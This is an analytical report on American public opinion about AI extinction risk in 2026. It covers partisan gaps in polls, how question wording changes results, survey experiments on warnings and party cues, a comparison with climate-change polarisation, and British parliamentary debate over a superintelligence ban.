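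The best evidence of influence on a particular bill comes from tracking changes to its text. Anthropic, which spent only $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, helped stall the Thune–Klobuchar plan that July by objecting to its terms. Researchers could learn more by comparing successive drafts with the wording companies asked for, but lobbying reports don't include that wording.

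## What does the public think about AI risk, and how far do the parties' voters differ?

Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and majorities of both parties' supporters think the government has done too little to regulate it. In 2023 conservatives worried about AI ending humanity as much as liberals did, but by September 2026 liberals worried far more than conservatives. Hardly anyone on either side voted in November mainly because of AI.

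### The main polls

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not. Adults also favoured, by 86% to 9%, requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation. In a separate poll of registered voters released a day earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails.

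In a September poll of adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", and there was concern about the pace in both parties (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. Slightly under half thought it highly important to compete with China, the main reason Trump and Johnson gave for not slowing down.

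Public First, a London polling firm (not the American super PAC network of the same name), surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump.

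CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

Most people wanted more AI regulation well before Coxon's post, though the warnings of September may have made the issue more urgent. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if AI developed more slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put a similar question to 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% answered "too little". When it interviewed mostly the same people again in June and July, the figure was 68%.

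### How liberals came to worry more

The best evidence of change comes from a question that YouGov asked in both 2023 and 2026, about concern that AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the results by ideology:

| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap (liberals minus conservatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 points |
| September 2026 | 61% | 44% | +17 points |
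| Change | +19 | −1 | +20 |

The gap between liberals and conservatives moved by 20 points, 19 of them because liberals' views changed. Conservatives were as worried in 2026 as they had been in 2023, so a politician who says the right has turned against the warnings is wrong, at least about voters.

Sampling error can't explain the 19-point change among liberals. If each group contained about 300 people, chance alone could shift a group's figure by only about 8 points between surveys. The one-point fall among conservatives and their small lead in 2023 could both be due to chance. Two surveys three years apart can't show when the change among liberals happened, and the people who called themselves liberal in 2026 are not all the same people who did so in 2023.

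Ideology also doesn't match party exactly. According to Gallup, 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative in 2024, but only 55% of Democrats called themselves liberal. YouGov's liberal group therefore leaves out much of the Democratic Party, and the gap between the parties is probably narrower than 17 points. On a related YouGov question in spring 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, a gap of 9 points, but that question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons.

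Republicans used to be the more worried party. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, 78% of Republican voters and 75% of Democratic voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The Pew Research Center asks the broader question of whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Its analysis *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to say they were since 2021, but that by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. A Clearer Thinking study from late 2025 found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on how much people worried about AI overall. Democrats seem to have become the more worried party only in the past year or so, but these surveys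 asked different questions and can't date the change exactly.

In Pew's newest survey, from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern has kept rising among young adults.

### Before and after the "hoax" post

Two of the polls were clearly taken after Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax on Monday 14 September. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online survey of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September, and an Economist/YouGov poll ran from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in the second poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, as did 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

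| Poll | Sample | Fieldwork or release | Timing against the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov trend | Liberals and conservatives | Released by 15 September | All or nearly all before |
| Politico | 2,064 adults | 13–15 September | On both sides of it |
| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters | 15–16 September | After |
| CBS News | Adults | Released 18 September | Uncertain |
| Economist/YouGov | Adults | 18–21 September | After |
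| Quinnipiac | Registered voters; adults | Released 29 and 30 September | Almost certainly after |
| AP-NORC | Adults | September | Uncertain |

Trump's post can't have caused the gap in YouGov's trend, because YouGov had finished its interviews by the day after he wrote it. He had told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction, so some respondents may have heard his view before answering. But he can hardly have persuaded conservatives to stop worrying, because the share who worried had barely changed since 2023.

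It is harder to tell whether Republicans changed their minds after the post, because the later polls used different questions. The 29% of Republicans who called the risks very serious in late September can't be compared with the 60% of Trump voters who saw at least a moderate risk a week earlier. Many people could have given both answers without changing their minds.

*Trump and AI*, a survey that began the day after the post, shows that many Republicans had not taken up Trump's position. Among Republicans, 77% approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation. Republican senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance the least popular position in America. That was more accurate for the whole electorate,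 19% of whom approved of Trump's handling of AI, than for Republicans.

On the broader question of how AI will affect their daily lives, 53% of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll expected more harm than good, little changed from March. A summer of security incidents, Coxon's resignation and the president's reply all came between the two polls.

### Do voters differ more over the danger or over the rules?

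Politico's poll is the most useful one here because the same people answered questions about both the risk and a pause. Harris and Trump voters were 10 points apart on whether AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. They were 14 points apart when choosing between pausing development because AI was already "good enough" and continuing it for the benefits, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters choosing the pause. With perhaps 700 voters on each side, the 4-point difference between the two gaps could easily be chance.

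| Question | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov, spring) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Risks of AI "very serious" (Economist/YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Pause development (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
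| Safety a higher priority than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |

The parties' voters are about 10 points apart on extinction and 14 to 22 points apart on a pause or more government regulation. So the partisan gap is probably larger on regulation than on belief in extinction. That would make sense if many Republicans dislike regulation whatever they think of AI. The gap almost disappeared on the question about safety and innovation, which didn't mention government.

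Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say there was "too little" regulation, but majorities of both, including 58% of Republicans, said so. On this question Republican voters were closer to Josh Hawley, who wants compulsory testing, than to Trump.

People seem to want rules against AI dangers even if they don't believe in those dangers. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), people supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, including a mandatory kill switch, tighter export controls on AI chips, and letting states pass safety laws if Congress did nothing.

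The public is also less cynical about the warnings than Cruz and Budd are. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### How the wording changes the answer

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% is nearly three times as high. Most of the difference probably comes from the polls' different questions, but some may come from their dates, because Jain's poll ran from 29 May to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack.

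A person can be concerned about an event without expecting it. Many homeowners worry about fire, but very few think their house will burn down this year. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because respondents may be rating how bad the event would be or how worried they are given its likelihood. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is weaker still, since something can threaten human survival without ending it.

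People don't use "likely" as a statistician would. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction in 2023, 44% of respondents said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. The threats also ranked differently depending on whether YouGov asked about likelihood or concern. Answers like these show which dangers feel real to people, but they aren't probability estimates that can be compared with Evan Hubinger's 10%.

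The headline figure also depends on which answers a journalist counts. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 37% saw a greater than moderate risk, and 17% were almost certain. Similarly, 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned, including 38% who were very concerned.

Whether a poll offers a compromise affects the results just as much. When Politico made respondents choose between a pause and carrying on, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to carry on. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Evidently, many people who would choose a pause over full speed prefer something in between, as CBS also found. Supporters and opponents of the Sanders–Casar bill could therefore each cite a poll in their favor.

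Public support for stopping AI development also depends on what the technology is called. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in late October that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. People can oppose superintelligence without giving up anything they already use, whereas stopping "powerful AI systems" might include stopping next year's chatbot.

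Checklists usually produce lower figures than direct questions, because people who are mildly concerned will often skip a box but will say so when asked outright. From 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select all the feelings they had about advances in AI from a list. 47% chose "concerned" and 54% chose "cautious". Texas Scorecard (2026) reported that 80% of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March poll were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

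Pollsters get different results even when they ask simply whether AI is moving too fast. In mid-September, Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of voters thought so, well below the 64% of adults in AP-NORC's poll. A difference between two pollsters' figures is therefore poor evidence that opinion has changed. YouGov's trend is more convincing because it comes from one company repeating its own question.

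### Jobs, children and electricity bills

Public concern about AI covers much more than extinction. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to leave fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, and only 5% expected more. In March, 70% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his chief worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

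In YouGov's spring survey, 79% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development and 84% about misinformation, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The questions were about technology in general, so social media probably accounts for part of the worry over children. Even so, a senator who wants to regulate AI will find more voters worried about technology's effect on children than about extinction.

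The public worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Most insiders' warnings that month, however, concerned loss of control.

Data centres are another separate grievance, which people can hold even if they think AI is perfectly safe. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed building one in their community, giving reasons such as electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%).

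On 3 November, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, reports that Edgewater, Florida, for example, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large data-centre companies that seek tax breaks. Votes like these are stronger evidence than poll answers, because the voters were making law. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where a project is planned and its opponents are organised, so 40 out of 41 exaggerates how one-sided the country is. The votes also show what people want near their homes, and are almost no evidence of whether they fear extinction.

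### Did AI decide many votes?

AI is weakest as a political issue on salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters relative to other issues, whichever side they take. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects polls from just before the midterms. When the New York Times and Siena asked voters to name, in their own words, the issue that mattered most to their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, which tied for 19th place, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

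After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice. "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent," its founder, Brent Buchanan, said at an event that Mills covered. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

These results are compatible because people can want something done about an issue without basing their vote on it. In Jain's poll, 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly, more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely cared more about at least two other issues. Some may think extinction is too distant, or doubt that any politician can prevent it. Others may have said "likely"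 without much conviction.

The format of the question also affects the results. Voters answer an open question with only what is already on their minds, while a list reminds them of issues they had forgotten. Asking about each issue separately produces the highest figures, because voters don't have to choose between them. CBS asked in its exit polls whether data centres had been a factor, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major one for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. This is compatible with Cygnal's 1%, because a voter can have ten major factors and only one decisive one. When Fox News asked voters how concerned they were about a series of issues, concern about AI had risen but was still far below concern about inflation (86%) and health care (81%).

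Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. The exit polls support this only in part. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but people who already leaned Democratic may simply have been more likely to oppose them. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Hashim concluded the morning after the election that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

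Arithmetic supports him. If 1% of voters switched from one party to the other because of AI, the margin would move by 2 points. Five weeks before the election, Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters showed Democrats ahead by 12 points in the contest for the House. A 2-point shift could decide a close seat but could not overturn a 12-point lead.

Democrats did have an advantage on AI by then, although it may have had little to do with AI. In the same poll, 42% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29% chose Republicans. That 13-point lead nearly matches the party's overall lead of 12, so many people were probably just naming the party they already preferred. In a poll from late February and early March that The Washington Times (2026) reported, Republicans had led by 20% to 19%, while 33% found both parties inadequate. Fox News (2026) had Democrats ahead by 51% to 46% in April,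 a lead within the margin of error. Most of AP-NORC's respondents in September saw no advantage for either party.

Campaigns acted as though the issue could win votes. Hashim and colleagues found that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its published messaging for almost half of the key battleground races. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction, but most of the messages concerned electricity bills and tax breaks for developers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event Mills covered that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", and were not angry about any one thing AI had done.

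Brad Carson of Public First argues that a small group of intense voters can still matter, since politics consists of combining such groups. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with gun safety and abortion, which have rarely been top-five issues for most voters but have swung elections because some people vote on nothing else. AI may develop such a following, but in 2026 it was still tiny, and legislators who ignored the extinction warnings had little reason to expect voters to punish them.

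## Do warnings and party signals change opinions about AI?

Warnings about AI change opinions, but usually only a little, and perhaps not for long. In experiments, people who have just read about AI's dangers take them somewhat more seriously, and a politician's statement about lost jobs makes people more likely to want the government to act. One team of researchers went back to its participants about two months later and could no longer detect any effect. Much less is known about party signals, because hardly anyone has tested whether learning where Trump or either party stands changes people's minds about AI regulation.

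### Why polls can't show what changed people's minds

YouGov found that liberals became much more worried about AI ending humanity between 2023 and 2026. In that time they may have heard the insiders' warnings, started using chatbots themselves, or come to distrust a president who was friendly to AI companies. A poll measures the combined effect of all these influences. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tentatively attributes a rise in awareness to faster AI progress and a summer of rogue-AI incidents, which is plausible, but the poll can't confirm it. Comparing people who have heard the warnings with people who haven't doesn't isolate the warnings' effect either, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

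In a survey experiment, researchers decide at random who sees a message. Suppose 1,000 people read a warning, another 1,000 read nothing, and everyone then answers the same question. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in party, age and existing worry about AI. If 56% of the readers and 50% of the others want stricter rules, the estimated effect of the warning is 6 percentage points. This is a net figure, so the warning might have won over 10 people in every 100 and put off 4.

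Asking the same people before and after a message provides weaker evidence. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk where Nate Soares, one of the two researchers, presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from about 51% to 57%. The event lasted about an hour, so it probably caused the rise. But some people may have raised their answers because they felt they ought to agree with the speaker, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unlike the general public.

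AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test in which ordinary Americans raised their risk estimates by an average of only 1.3%. When the researchers included counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them.

### Does worry about extinction displace other worries?

The largest experiments on extinction warnings tested the claim that such warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

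Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

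The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
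| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a result that could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them had been false, about three would still have passed the usual 5% test by chance.

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm. The average rating rose by 0.25, the same as if one reader in four had moved up one step on the five-point scale and nobody else had moved. Only one result supports the distraction argument, a fall of 0.42 in how much people thought immediate harms would matter. That fall narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold, and the rating rose slightly in the larger June experiment. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

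The warnings don't seem to make ordinary readers care less about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

### Extinction, jobs and other ways to frame the danger

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read a packet of articles about catastrophic risks. After reading, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but the results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. The questions about safety testing differed between the two surveys, so the wording may explain some of the drop in confidence. The result on AI's effect on society is more convincing because both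 surveys used the same question.

Their main experiment compared 718 other people and found that describing an AI system in human terms, such as by saying that it "thinks", made little or no difference to readers' opinions. What an article reports about AI seems to affect opinions more than whether it makes the machine sound human.

The best evidence on jobs comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues' *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, attributed to a fictitious politician with no named party. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised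 it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Wanting politicians to act did not make people more active themselves. The researchers invited everyone to sign a petition, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by about 3 points. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did. Responses to the statements did not differ significantly by political ideology, which suggests that left and right may react similarly to an argument about AI and jobs when it carries no party label.

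Campaigners want to know which danger to mention first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people respond badly to talk of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. Both responded well to a story that began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and only then reached catastrophe. Participants were not randomly assigned to different messages, so the results show what people liked hearing but not whether it changed their minds. Trump and Johnson relied heavily on the China argument, but comparable tests of it are hard to find.

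### Does it matter who gives the warning?

An audience might trust Coxon, who gave up his job, more than Amodei, whose company was about to sell shares. No published experiment seems to have compared a departing employee's warnings with a chief executive's.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether people respond differently to a message about AI when it comes from a scientist rather than a journalist. They gave 2,142 Americans a positive message about AI and the environment, a negative one, or none. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes they measured, a preference about refrigerators.

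However, neither messenger had anything obvious to gain, so the experiment does not test the suspicion that AI executives are advertising their products. It also shows that beliefs can move much further than policy views. The negative message moved people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points overall, but raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length.

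### Do voters follow their party on AI?

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that its supporters use to form their opinions. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour several kinds of AI moderation, such as measures for safety and against bias. The paper interprets this as a sign that party leaders shape opinion, but people who favour such measures may be drawn to those parties, or the leaders may be following their voters. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

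Few experiments have tested whether warnings and party signals change opinions about AI regulation, and none seems to have covered the extinction warnings. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) came close by randomly varying both the message and its source, but its topics were racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models.

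There is strong evidence that voters follow leaders on other issues. Trump has at times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same subject. For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used this by telling some people that he supported the liberal version of a policy and others that he supported the conservative version. Republicans tended to move toward whichever position they were told he held, and those who identified most strongly with the party were among the most likely to follow him. Voters could be easy to lead on AI, since few have made it a priority. Yet just after Trump's "hoax" post, many Republicans had still not adopted his position.

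### The example of climate change

Americans' views on climate change were once much less partisan. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries such as China from cutting emissions. That autumn President Bill Clinton's White House campaigned for action on global warming, and opponents campaigned against it. In *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate about Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000), Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser compared surveys from before and after these campaigns. The share of strong Democrats who believed that global warming was happening rose from about 73% to 87%, while among strong Republicans it barely changed, from 68% to 69%.

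YouGov's figures on AI look very similar, with a large rise among liberals and almost no change among conservatives. Republican opinion on climate changed later. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011) analysed Gallup polls in *The Politicization of Climate Change*. In 2001, about half of Republicans and 60% of Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010, the figures were about 30% and 70%.

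Democratic politicians may also have contributed to Republican scepticism about climate change. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that this scepticism tended to grow after news coverage carried more messages from Democratic politicians. If opinions about AI work the same way, Sanders, Jeffries and Obama could put Republicans off the warnings by endorsing them, even if Trump never mentioned the subject again.

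The comparison also helps explain why AI was less divisive at first. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators of both parties cooperated partly because the parties had not yet signalled settled positions on AI, so a bill's sponsors could present it as part of a less contentious subject. Cooperation grew harder as AI became linked to subjects on which the parties already disagreed. This fits what happened in 2025, when Trump attacked Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms but exempted child safety from his campaign against state AI laws.

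In other ways, AI differs from climate change. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of several leading AI labs have endorsed the warnings about their own products. Republicans who trust business leaders more than they trust Democrats can therefore hear the warning from people they trust. Republican politicians were also openly divided over AI in September 2026, which sent their voters a mixed signal. Climate scientists could point to a long record of measurements, while AI insiders disagree about a danger that has no precedent. Party loyalty might therefore shape opinion more on AI, although the measurements did not prevent a partisan split over climate. The speed of AI development also matters, because one serious accident could change opinion faster than years of party messages.

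### How long do the effects last outside a survey?

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no differences between people who had read different statements. If people dropped out of each group at the same rate, the groups had roughly 700 to 900 members, and chance alone could produce a gap of almost 5 points between two of them. The follow-up would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed a remaining effect of 2 or 3 points.

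Effects may be smaller in real life than in survey experiments, because people can ignore the news but survey participants are paid to read it. If a story moves its readers by 6 points but reaches only a fifth of the public, national opinion moves by 1.2 points. Readers also encounter the opposing view soon afterwards. But real warnings come repeatedly and friends discuss them, which could make the effects larger. An experiment run now might also understate the effect of the first warning someone hears, because many people in the comparison group will already have seen Coxon's post or read about it.

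Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) tested the effect of real news by persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Discussion of a subject on Twitter rose by about a fifth on the first day, and the opinions expressed there shifted about 2 percentage points towards the slant of the stories. Ordinary coverage can therefore affect public debate, though the people who post about politics are a small and unusual part of the electorate.

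### An experiment on September 2026

One trial was already running when Coxon resigned. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from 21 August to 1 November, asked participants to think about different aspects of their identity and then divide $100 among four organisations. The researchers could compare people who took part before and after Trump's "hoax" post. But Amodei called for a slowdown only two days before the post, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

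A better test would copy Barber and Pope, because Trump has again given signals in both directions. He first published his "hoax" post, and then came the White House accord, which left open the possibility of making its safety steps law. Researchers could tell one group of Republicans about the post, tell another about the accord, and tell a third nothing about Trump. They would then ask everyone whether the law should require outside audits of AI models. If Republicans were following Trump, the first group would support audits less than the third, and the second group would support them more. Both signals are real, so the researchers would not have to deceive participants.

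The same survey could randomly attribute one warning of extinction to Coxon, Amodei or Hinton to test whether the messenger's motives matter. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes about 1,600 people in each, so the three groups in the Trump test alone would need about 4,800 Republicans. The researchers should also question respondents again a month later, since an effect that disappears within weeks would give a politician little reason to fear the next election.

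## Do parties in other countries divide over the same warnings?

In Britain, the European Union and South Korea, the main parties of left and right have disagreed much less about AI's dangers than American politicians did in 2026. They have argued more about whether to write binding rules, and several of those arguments were between governments and legislators, including some from the governments' own parties. Many conservatives outside the United States did not resist the warnings, which suggests that dislike of regulation alone does not explain why American conservatives did.

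### Britain's Conservatives and the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, a British Conservative prime minister, hosted the first international summit on the dangers of frontier AI. In a speech on 26 October 2023, he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. A week later, ministers and AI executives met at Bletchley Park for the summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also set up a government institute to test such models.

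Sunak did not want a law, however. He said Britain would "not rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Ralph Norman, the South Carolina Republican, made the same argument in 2026. Much like Mike Johnson, Sunak believed in the danger but preferred to wait.

The parties did differ over legislation at the general election of July 2024. Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar* contrasts the Conservatives' "light touch" approach with the careful regulation, especially of frontier AI, that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens wanted. Labour gave the most detail. Its manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, which Mishcon de Reya's *Key AI commitments of the major UK political parties* (2024) treats as the core of the party's AI policy. Left and right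 were divided over how to control AI rather than whether it was dangerous, since the Conservatives had just hosted a summit on the danger.

### What became of Labour's promise

Labour won and repeated the promise in its first legislative programme that July, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2026. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

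On 8 September 2026, the day of Coxon's post, the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament signed a letter asking Andy Burnham, the new Labour prime minister, to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, and 15 former ministers. John McDonnell, from Labour's left, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, both signed. The nearest equivalent in Washington, the Sanders–Casar bill, had no Republican sponsors.

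The bill had little chance because the government opposed it, and a British government with a majority largely controls what the House of Commons passes. The 70 signatories are only about 5% of Parliament, and many are peers, who don't answer to voters. The letter shows that a ban can attract British conservatives, but not how many.

Other parliamentarians pressed for powers short of a ban. The day before Coxon's post, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers wanted the government to have emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Later in September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with stronger independent oversight. Ministers replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators.

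### A government that believes the warnings

Burnham was reluctant to legislate, but not because he doubted the warnings. In the week of Trump's "hoax" post, IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026) reported that Louise Haigh, a British minister, was preparing to urge governments to heed the experts. A few days later, Burnham told the United Nations that everyone had heard the warnings and had to take them seriously, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish report.

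On 30 November he went further. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four safeguards he wants other countries to accept:

- people can control AI, and can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
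- developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

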